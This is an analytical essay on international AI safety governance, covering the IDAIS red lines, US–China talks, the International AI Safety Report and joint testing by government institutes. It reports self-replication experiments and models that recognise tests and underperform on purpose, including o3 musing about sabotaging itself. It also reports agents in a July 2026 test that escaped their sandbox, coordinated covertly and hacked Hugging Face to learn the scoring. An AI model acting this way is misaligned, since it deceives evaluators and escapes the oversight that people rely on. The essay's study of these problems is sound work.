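Nineteen people signed the first statement, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text. The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register all models above a certain capability level and require independent audits. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also wanted "red lines" that would force the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies, but did not say where the lines should be.

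The second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of five red lines for AI. In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories called the list incomplete and promised to add to it.

| Red line | What they wanted to rule out |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | An AI system that can copy or improve itself without a human's explicit approval and help; building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying |
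| Power seeking | An AI system that acts to increase its own power and influence unduly |
| Assisting weapon development | An AI system that makes people substantially more able to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons convention |
| Cyberattacks | An AI system that can, on its own, carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses or similar harm |
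| Deception | An AI system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a model that could rob a bank by hacking its computers unaided would cross the cyberattack line even if it never did so. The line on power seeking forbids conduct, and the meaning of "unduly" is open to long dispute. The lines are firmer than the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, but a regulator would still have to decide how large a loss counts as serious and how to measure an increase in someone's ability to design a weapon.

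The scientists wanted developers to prove that their models would not cross the lines, instead of leaving regulators to prove that a model would. Countries would adopt matching rules, and companies could sell AI abroad only if their country's rules passed an international audit.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai soon tested the first line. In December 2024 they reported giving two openly available models software tools and telling them to copy themselves. A Meta model produced a separate working copy in half of the trials and an Alibaba model in nine out of ten. The researchers said the models had crossed the self-replication red line. A human had told the models to make the copies but had not helped, so whether they crossed it depends on whether approval alone is enough, and the Beijing text requires both approval and help. One of the researchers, Xudong Pan, signed the next year's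 statement in Shanghai.

### The Venice proposals

The third meeting, in September 2024, produced the most detailed plan, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Its first part, on emergencies, proposed that each country give a national authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents, and that an international body bring these authorities together. The authorities would agree on a minimum set of precautions, including model registration, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires" (warning signs set in advance).

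The second part was a safety assurance framework. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that would shut the model down if it operated in conditions the safety case did not cover.

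The scientists wanted safety cases because testing gives only a rough picture of a model. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about 3/*n* of the time. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million clean tests that resemble real use, and a model that recognises tests could invalidate the result. Engineers in other fields avoid this problem by arguing from a system's design that it is safe, but nobody yet understands large AI models well enough to do that with confidence.

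The third part was independent research on verification, paid for by governments and philanthropists through dedicated funds. The aim was to let a government check a developer's test results without exposing the company's secrets, and perhaps later to let one state check another's declarations about large training runs. Possible methods included outside audits, tamper-resistant software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The sealed seismic stations that Pugwash scientists proposed in 1962 had a similar purpose, but engineers already knew how to build seismometers, while the methods for AI still needed research.

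### Shanghai and London

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists moved from predictions to evidence, writing that some existing AI systems had already shown an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They repeated the call for safety assurance and asked for red lines that an international body could verify. They also wanted research on systems that are safe by design, so developers would not have to add safeguards afterwards.

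The fifth meeting, in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about people misusing AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces the meeting's statement in English and Chinese. The signatories warned that within a year individuals and groups with few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They asked the United States and China to take particular responsibility for coordination. They proposed that governments and developers set thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities, and that a model exceeding one face testing and a delayed release under a legal compact. Companies would check the identities of people using the most dangerous abilities, and governments would require DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

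The London signatories did not mention the Beijing red lines, although they described models that had come close to two of them. They wrote that some frontier systems could now carry out offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks, and that controlled studies had found that AI systems gave substantial help with virology. They also dropped the request that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Their forecast about cyberattacks is more useful than most warnings in such statements, because anyone can check it in April 2027.

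### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the think tank The Future Society and Russell's centre at Berkeley launched a much larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its more than 200 prominent supporters, including Bengio and Russell, urged governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026, but left the choice of lines to them. The Verge reported that Niki Iliadis of The Future Society wanted an independent global institution "with teeth" to enforce the lines eventually. Russell said that developers could comply by not building AI of human-level generality until they knew how to make it safe.

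Governments are about to miss the deadline. In December 2026, Krasodomski was still urging Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, and thought it would need the support of both the United States and China (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026). The deadline gave governments fifteen months, which was very little time given that the test-ban powers took five years to agree on a partial ban.

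The supporters also struggled to agree on the details. At a later meeting in Athens, participants discussed seven areas, including manipulation, loss of control, autonomous weapons and human rights. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) notes that the specific lines proposed there had notable support but not full consensus. A year after the launch, the campaigners concentrated on the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit it.

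### The official talks

The US sent a technical team to the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Despite this mismatch, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that November that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

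Official talks restarted after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to find ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. Trade negotiators took charge of the subject. Fudan University researchers thought this was practical because those teams already met often, but they expected it to pull the talks towards trade questions such as export controls.

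On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Neither government defined an incident. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

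Bessent expected the next round of talks, in November, to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a day before that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

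After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weak word because it includes a human who approves an AI system's recommendation within seconds.

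### Did officials use the scientists' work?

Ya-Qin Zhang made the strongest claim of influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he said that many governments, including China's, had referred to the statements when writing policies and regulations. He did not name a policy, and as a founder he had an interest in saying so. The organisers also reported, in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, that senior Chinese officials in Beijing had been enthusiastic about the red lines, though officials often show enthusiasm to distinguished guests.

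The scientists had access to officials. In addition to the presentations, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Some signatories also held public posts, including Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice and was a senior official at Singapore's technology regulator.

The best evidence that the dialogues had influence inside China comes from the country's AI safety institute, formed in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded from the institute's history that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems, though they change as they spread. Several institutions behind the institute, including Tsinghua, employ people who had signed the dialogues' statements. But Chinese researchers also read foreign papers and develop ideas of their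 own, so the dialogues were not the only source of these ideas.

For the decisions of the two governments, the public record mostly shows that one thing happened after another.

| Scientists' proposal | Later official step | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and contingency plans shared between countries (Venice, September 2024) | Incident channel agreed (September 2026) | Cold War hotlines; reporting rules already in force in several places |
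| Joint action against misuse by non-state actors (London, April 2026) | Bessent gives this as the aim of the talks (May 2026) | The same new AI models alarmed scientists and officials |
| Ways to prevent AI escaping human control (the first four meetings, 2023 to 2025) | Xi mentions loss of control in a speech (July 2026) | Advice from other Chinese scientists; a different meaning of "control" |

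Sequences like these are weak evidence that the scientists influenced the talks. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that they had real influence. Suppose also that the governments had a 70 percent chance of agreeing to an incident channel with that influence, and a 60 percent chance without it. News of the channel should then raise the observer's estimate only to 33 percent (0.21 ÷ 0.63). A memo citing the Venice statement would raise it much more. Evangelista found evidence of this kind for the Pugwash scientists in Moscow archives decades later, but nobody can yet search the equivalent files in Beijing.

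Xi's speech is a good example of the difficulty. It contained his first known public mention of losing control of AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary from Stanford University. But the Communist Party's main theoretical journal had just published an essay that seemed to treat human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI, so Xi may not have meant what the scientists mean by the phrase. He also has other advisers. Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who had briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned publicly that July about losing control of self-improving AI, and his name is not on any of the first four IDAIS lists.

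Other unofficial talks may also deserve some credit. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), R. David Edelman described seven years of a separate track-two dialogue on AI and national security, which began well before IDAIS.

### Objections and replies

The organisers invite people who already take extreme risks seriously, so a statement is weak evidence of what most AI researchers believe. Of the 32 people who signed in Venice, four worked for the Safe AI Forum and another ran FAR.AI. Defenders can fairly answer that the meetings were meant to find out what well-connected people from rival countries could agree on, not to survey researchers. That answer defends the proposals well but does little to defend forecasts such as the London warning about cyberattacks, which would have been more convincing from a broader group.

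Critics also doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely. Two of the Shanghai signatories work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to a government ministry. Public criticism of state policy can also end a career in China. The Beijing red lines do not cover mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That may reflect the group's focus on catastrophes, but Chinese scientists would also have found it hard to sign a text condemning their government's use of either.

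Still, Yao and Zhang endorsed measures in London that would heavily affect Chinese developers, who release many of the best open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They supported delaying such releases where tests found dangerous cyber abilities, and removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the data used to train these models. A signature that the state tolerates is also useful evidence of what Beijing might accept.

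The Chinese government is unlikely to accept a slowdown on American terms. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a blockade, according to Kimmel in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Before the Washington summit, Chinese commentators argued that the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the race, Asia Times (2026) reported. To Beijing, the scientists' proposal to shut countries with weak rules out of world markets could look like another American restriction. But the same audit would apply to American companies, and the London statement calls for each leading country to build its own capacity to test models. Trump's remark about guardrails suggests that Washington would not accept a slowdown on Chinese terms either.

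Some people in Washington think that talking to China about AI could backfire. Their caution is reasonable because past talks turned into exchanges of grievances, and the two countries accuse each other of bad faith. China could use discussions of safety testing to learn what American models can do, or to argue for looser export controls without conceding anything. Supporters of the talks answer that low trust makes it more important for rivals to understand each other's intentions. Chinese specialists made a similar case at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, when they discussed whether track-two dialogue was "merely talking" and pointed to the value of shared terms.

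The risk depends on what the two sides share. Detailed test results could show a rival where a model is strong, and some methods of testing for weapons knowledge would help someone build a weapon. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests keeping some evaluations classified while scientists standardise others for open use. An incident alert can reveal even less, because a government could warn that a model had been stolen, or was attacking computers abroad, without explaining how the model worked.

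## The International AI Safety Report

A statement from the dialogues carries only the authority of the people who signed it. Some governments had wanted something more official since 2018, when France and Canada announced their plan for an AI version of the IPCC.

The United States was the only member of the G7, a group of rich democracies, to refuse to join the panel at first. Trump administration officials feared that it would encourage regulation and slow American companies. The United States joined in May 2020, partly to counter China. By then the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI. It opened that June with 14 countries and the European Union as members, and with a secretariat at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

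The Partnership's experts formed working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Bengio co-chaired the group on responsible AI. The experts mostly ran separate projects, such as advising governments on using AI against climate change. Nobody asked them to review the whole field at regular intervals, and China was not a member. In July 2024 the Partnership merged with the OECD's own work on AI, which brought it to 44 members. France and Canada had wanted an assessment body, but they probably had to give that up to get the United States to join.

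### From Bletchley to Delhi

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, revived the idea in October 2023, when he proposed a global expert panel inspired by the IPCC. A week later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union attended the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries present agreed to support a report on the science of AI risk, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. Because the countries were commissioning a report rather than founding an organisation, they had no treaty or budget to negotiate, and an interim edition was ready in six months.

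The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) preceded the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which was published in January 2025. The opinion article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) argues that one report a year is too slow and makes the case for shorter "Key Updates". The first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covers new capabilities, and the second (Bengio, 2025) covers safeguards.

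| Edition | Published | Contributing experts | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | Seoul summit |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | Paris summit |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | smaller team | New capabilities and their risks |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | smaller team | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | February 2026 | over 100 | Delhi summit |

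The 2026 edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each full edition came out shortly before a summit. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), so if this pattern holds, a third edition would appear in the first half of that year.

### How the team writes it

Each participating country or organisation nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. Some nominees are officials, while others work at universities or companies. In 2025 the American member came from the Department of Commerce, the Chinese member from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Japanese member from Sony. The panel helped shape the scope of the interim report, but for the 2026 edition it gave "technical feedback only".

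A team of more than 30 people writes the text under Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists review early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to the panel, to about two dozen senior advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The advisers include Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang, who all fear extreme risks, but also Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 draft. No Chinese developer is listed among that draft's reviewers, although Zhipu AI reviewed the 2025 edition.

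The writers act on comments where they think it appropriate. Their published procedure, unlike the IPCC's, does not require them to answer each comment in writing. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the report.

The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, as PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. Nine of the secretariat's 14 members in 2026 worked at the institute, and the other five worked at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Britain therefore pays much of the cost, and it owns the copyright. It agreed at the start that the scientists would be completely independent, though it could presumably end the series by withdrawing its staff.

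The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies. The 2026 edition says that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, and that there is little evidence such plans work, but it does not say whether the law should require these plans.

### One chair or 195 governments

Any government can hold up a sentence in the IPCC's summary, but none can do that to Bengio, so his report can move much faster. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models in programming, science and abstract reasoning. The faster process allowed Bengio to add a note before publication in January 2025, warning readers that AI had advanced since the writers assessed the risks. He also admitted that he had been among the experts who thought one of the test results was out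 of reach.

An IPCC-style timetable would be too slow for this subject. Bengio and colleagues cite a measure showing that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents would complete tasks about three times as long after one year (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3) and about 4,000 times as long after seven years (2¹² = 4,096), roughly the length of the IPCC's last cycle. The trend may well not last that long, but a report describing the first year's agents would be out of date long before the seventh.

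Bengio's panel gains speed by not requiring governments to accept its findings. Governments at the IPCC accept every sentence of the summary, but the negotiators of a country that nominates someone to Bengio's panel can still dispute any finding at the next meeting. The panel also endorses no particular policy. This arrangement helps a government learn about AI risks quickly, but is much less useful to two governments that need to convince each other.

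### Tracing one finding to its sources

The 2026 edition reports that models now often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. This affects many of the report's other findings, because tests supply much of the evidence.

The report cites five sources as evidence that models can do this. Two are safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Apollo Research, a British testing group, produced the third with OpenAI, and the British AI Security Institute produced the fourth. The fifth, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), measured the ability directly by giving models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and asking how likely each was to be a test. In random pairs of one test transcript and one real one, the best model had given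 the test the higher likelihood 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes the result. In several experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. The 2026 edition reproduces some of the intermediate text that o3 generated in one such test, including a suggestion that the task might be a test and a question about whether to "purposely sabotage ourselves". In the study by Apollo and OpenAI, researchers trained o3 to take fewer covert actions against its instructions, and the rate of these actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But after the training, o3's reasoning also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this accounted for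 part of the fall.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 5 percent of them. If the next version recognises 90 percent of its tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 1 percent and may conclude that the model has become five times safer, even though it misbehaves just as often in real use.

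Nobody yet knows how large the effect is in ordinary safety testing, where evaluators do not give the model a reason to do badly, so the report is right to say only that dangerous abilities "could" go undetected. The five sources are also less independent than they look. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, is an author of two of them, another Apollo researcher belongs to the report's writing group, and the British institute hosts the secretariat. The finding is still fairly credible, because Anthropic and OpenAI had little to gain from announcing that their safety tests were becoming less reliable.

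### "Some experts"

The wording of this finding became stronger within a few months. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues attributed it to "a small number of studies", mostly in laboratories, and stressed how uncertain the implications were. By February 2026 they wrote that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests". Readers cannot tell how much stronger the second version is, because the report has no scale like the IPCC's for translating words into probabilities or levels of confidence.

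The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts and tries to explain them. The 2026 edition reports that some experts find it implausible that people could lose control of AI altogether, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. It traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. It also presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Each section lists the evidence that is missing.

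This avoids false precision, and any single probability for loss of control would be hard to defend. But a minister who reads that "some experts" expect a catastrophe cannot tell whether that means one in 20 or half of them. A confidence rating for each main finding would help, without requiring the writers to invent probabilities. They could also restore the separate section for differing views from the 2024 interim report. Neither full edition has kept it, so a panel member who disagrees with the chair no longer has an obvious place to say so.

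### What has happened since February 2026

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. It defined loss of control as a situation in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the OpenAI case and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

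By the report's definition this was not a loss of control, since people stopped the agents, but it does make part of the assessment look too reassuring. The report had said that models showing such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or were caught, and that agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to be a serious danger. Its warning about tests has proved more accurate. In early December OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page.

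No Key Update appears to have come out after July, although one would have been the obvious way to reassess the evidence. A government relying on the report in December 2026 is using evidence at least a year old.

### The United States steps back

In January 2025 the panel had members from 30 countries, including the United States. A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) listed 29, the same countries without the United States. The report describes the panel's nominees as coming from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that exceeds 30 only because it includes the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

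Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce, which had provided the American panel member, did not explain why. The government may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies generally, since the order to leave the IPCC and 65 others came less than a month before publication.

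The report lost little information without the American government's backing, because American academics and companies took part as before, but it did lose legitimacy. China and Britain still back it, while the government with the most power over the mostly American companies that lead in AI does not. If Washington later disputes a finding, nobody can reply that its own nominee saw the final text and did not object. Under IPCC rules, an American objection could have blocked the summary, so the chair's discretion at least ensured that the other governments got their report.

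### Has anyone acted on it?

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* counts the International AI Safety Report among the summits' early achievements, but this assessment is not evidence that any government acted differently because of the report.

The report's influence is easiest to trace in California, where a group of experts convened by the governor drew on the January report in its own 2025 report on frontier AI policy. The legislature then cited that group's work in SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. However, Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the Californian report, had also worked on the international one, so the ideas could have reached California's lawmakers without it. Similarly, Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Daniel Privitera, the international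 report's lead writer, was a vice-chair. Haas expected expert communities to gain influence in this way, through members who take up official roles, but this overlap makes the document's effect almost impossible to separate from that of its authors.

Scientists have used the report more openly. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities states that it builds on the 2025 edition, which gave the Consensus authors a shared list of risks to start from.

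The evidence that the report influenced company policies is weak. Sixteen companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when Bengio had only an interim edition to present, so the 12 frameworks of 2025 were not necessarily a response to the January report. Companies also had other reasons to write them, including new laws.

### Scope, sources and the chair

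Critics have long complained that the summits favour speculative dangers over present ones, and the 2026 edition gave them further grounds by dropping the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. Neither full edition has a section on military uses. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South safety is closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power, though these are not the report's main subjects.

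Bengio answers that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies cover the rest. The United Nations panel does study human rights, the economy and child safety, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but a government that reads only the better-known report will get a lopsided picture of AI's harms.

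The report's dependence on companies for information is harder to fix. Bengio and his colleagues can assess only published information, which leaves out much of what developers know about their training data, internal tests and unreleased models. They mark with an asterisk any source that an AI company published or that mostly company employees wrote, which is more than many scientific reviews do. The rule has gaps, though. The study by Apollo and OpenAI has no asterisk, although OpenAI took part and one of its models was a subject. The International AI Safety Report lists missing information as one of the main obstacles to managing AI risks, but Bengio and his colleagues cannot require companies to provide it.

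The last complaint is about Bengio. He co-founded the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and started LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI. He co-chairs the United Nations panel. In September 2026, he told the members of the UN Security Council that they faced "an unprecedented threat" from uncontrolled AI agents (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Other eminent researchers strongly disagree with him. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has called fears of human extinction "complete B.S."

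The report's text is fairly good evidence that Bengio has not used it as a platform. Its claims about loss of control are far more cautious than those in his speeches, and in hindsight slightly too cautious. It cites sceptics, and its writing group includes Sayash Kapoor, who wrote a book with Narayanan on what AI cannot do. Still, a government that wants to dismiss the findings without reading them can point to the chair's campaigning. A second chair with different views would remove much of that excuse, but would slow the work somewhat. The United Nations panel already has two chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

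## The network of government AI testing institutes

Bengio and his colleagues review published evidence, while AI safety institutes produce new evidence by testing models. Their staff give a model questions, or tools and a task such as breaking into a practice computer system, and score what it does. Specialists also try to get dangerous help out of the model to test its safeguards. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit.

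### Ten members and a new name

Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 that their institutes should cooperate. That November, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which was the first chair.

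After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), presented this as a refocus on long-term priorities. The more obvious change was the loss of the word "safety", which MLex put in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Earlier that year Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its own institute, and the Trump administration had turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dropping the word probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The new name is also more accurate, because the members compare ways of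 measuring models and have not set common limits on risk.

China is not a member, and the published reports mention no Chinese role in the joint tests. China had no institute when the network began. Australian researchers ran some of the tests in Mandarin, and all the models the network has named came from American or French developers. Chinese scientists could still repeat much of the work, since the network published its multilingual questions and used models that anyone can download. But the Chinese government had no say in the methods and has little reason to accept the results.

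### The three joint exercises

The network's members have published three joint exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced each member's role in these exercises and found no later ones.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Anonymised, labelled A to F |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9 |
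| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Harmful requests of five kinds; hacking | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents; hacking |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |

The first joint exercise was a rehearsal in which the three leading institutes gave the same model the same well-known tests to see whether they would get the same scores.

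For the second, the members translated English prompts into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. These covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's rules. Singapore ran them on two models in all ten languages, and a third model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Native speakers at the institutes also graded the answers, and their grades overrode the model's. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the native speakers accepted, on average, 85 percent of one model's answers and 74 percent of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and none fell more than about 15 points behind. Britain separately ran two hacking tests, one of them supplied by France, on Mistral Large.

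The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools and act in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that the agents could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a file of messages when one of them contains a password. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and France contributed others from an existing test. Singapore ran the main tests. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour from start to finish, and people then graded it again.

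Agent A passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and agent B 23 percent. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not work the tools, so not every failure was a harmful act. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 40 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so small gaps between languages mean little. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* later used more realistic tasks to study data leaks during routine work.

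### Why scores change when the model does not

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports on the first exercise, which produced the clearest lesson about measurement. These scores are all percentages for the same model.

| Institute | School maths | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
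| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three teams shared their code and found that the differences in their maths results came from limits on answer length and from how their software picked the final answer out of the text. In Singapore's first run, the model got 10.1 percent of the questions wrong. The corrected figure was 3.8 percent, so the set-up had caused more than half of the apparent mistakes.

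The reading scores differed because the American team wrote detailed instructions and let the model reason step by step, while the other teams gave it basic instructions. The American team had therefore measured what the model could do with expert help. None of the teams had made an error.

If the score measured a dangerous ability and countries had agreed to require extra safeguards above 80 percent, this model would need them under the American method but not under the British or Singaporean one. Governments therefore need to agree on the method before they can apply a shared threshold consistently. The test does not have to be perfect, since a rule can specify the procedure as well as the number. The rule could also count the best score that any competent team obtains, because a criminal would try more than one approach.

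Translation adds further errors. Some Telugu prompts were translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu. One model answered more than three-quarters of its Telugu prompts in English. Annotators often marked answers harmless because the answers had nothing to do with the question. Canadian researchers found that one agent seemed harder to trick in Farsi than in English when the user's request was innocent. They attributed this to the agent's trouble with Farsi instructions and tools, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

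Automatic grading is cheap but was unreliable where the institutes most needed it. In the second exercise, the AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway, which the AI grader accepted. In tests of agents, the two AI graders disagreed with people about 23 and 28 percent of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Even the lower figure is as large as the gap between the two agents' pass rates. Human graders were not fully consistent either. Four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second look.

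In the hacking tests of the third exercise, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office varied one setting at a time. Doubling the text an agent could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) hardly improved its results. Faults in the tests mattered more. Between 13 and 40 percent of failed attempts, depending on the model, showed signs of a problem such as a missing file, and the instructions for one task gave a file the wrong name. Faults like these, and Singapore's first maths result, make a model look less able than it is. Underestimating a model's hacking ability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

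The results also depend on how attempts are counted. On the easier set of 79 hacking tasks, each model solved about half of the tasks on some attempts but not others. A model that succeeds one time in five scores 20 percent on average, but it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

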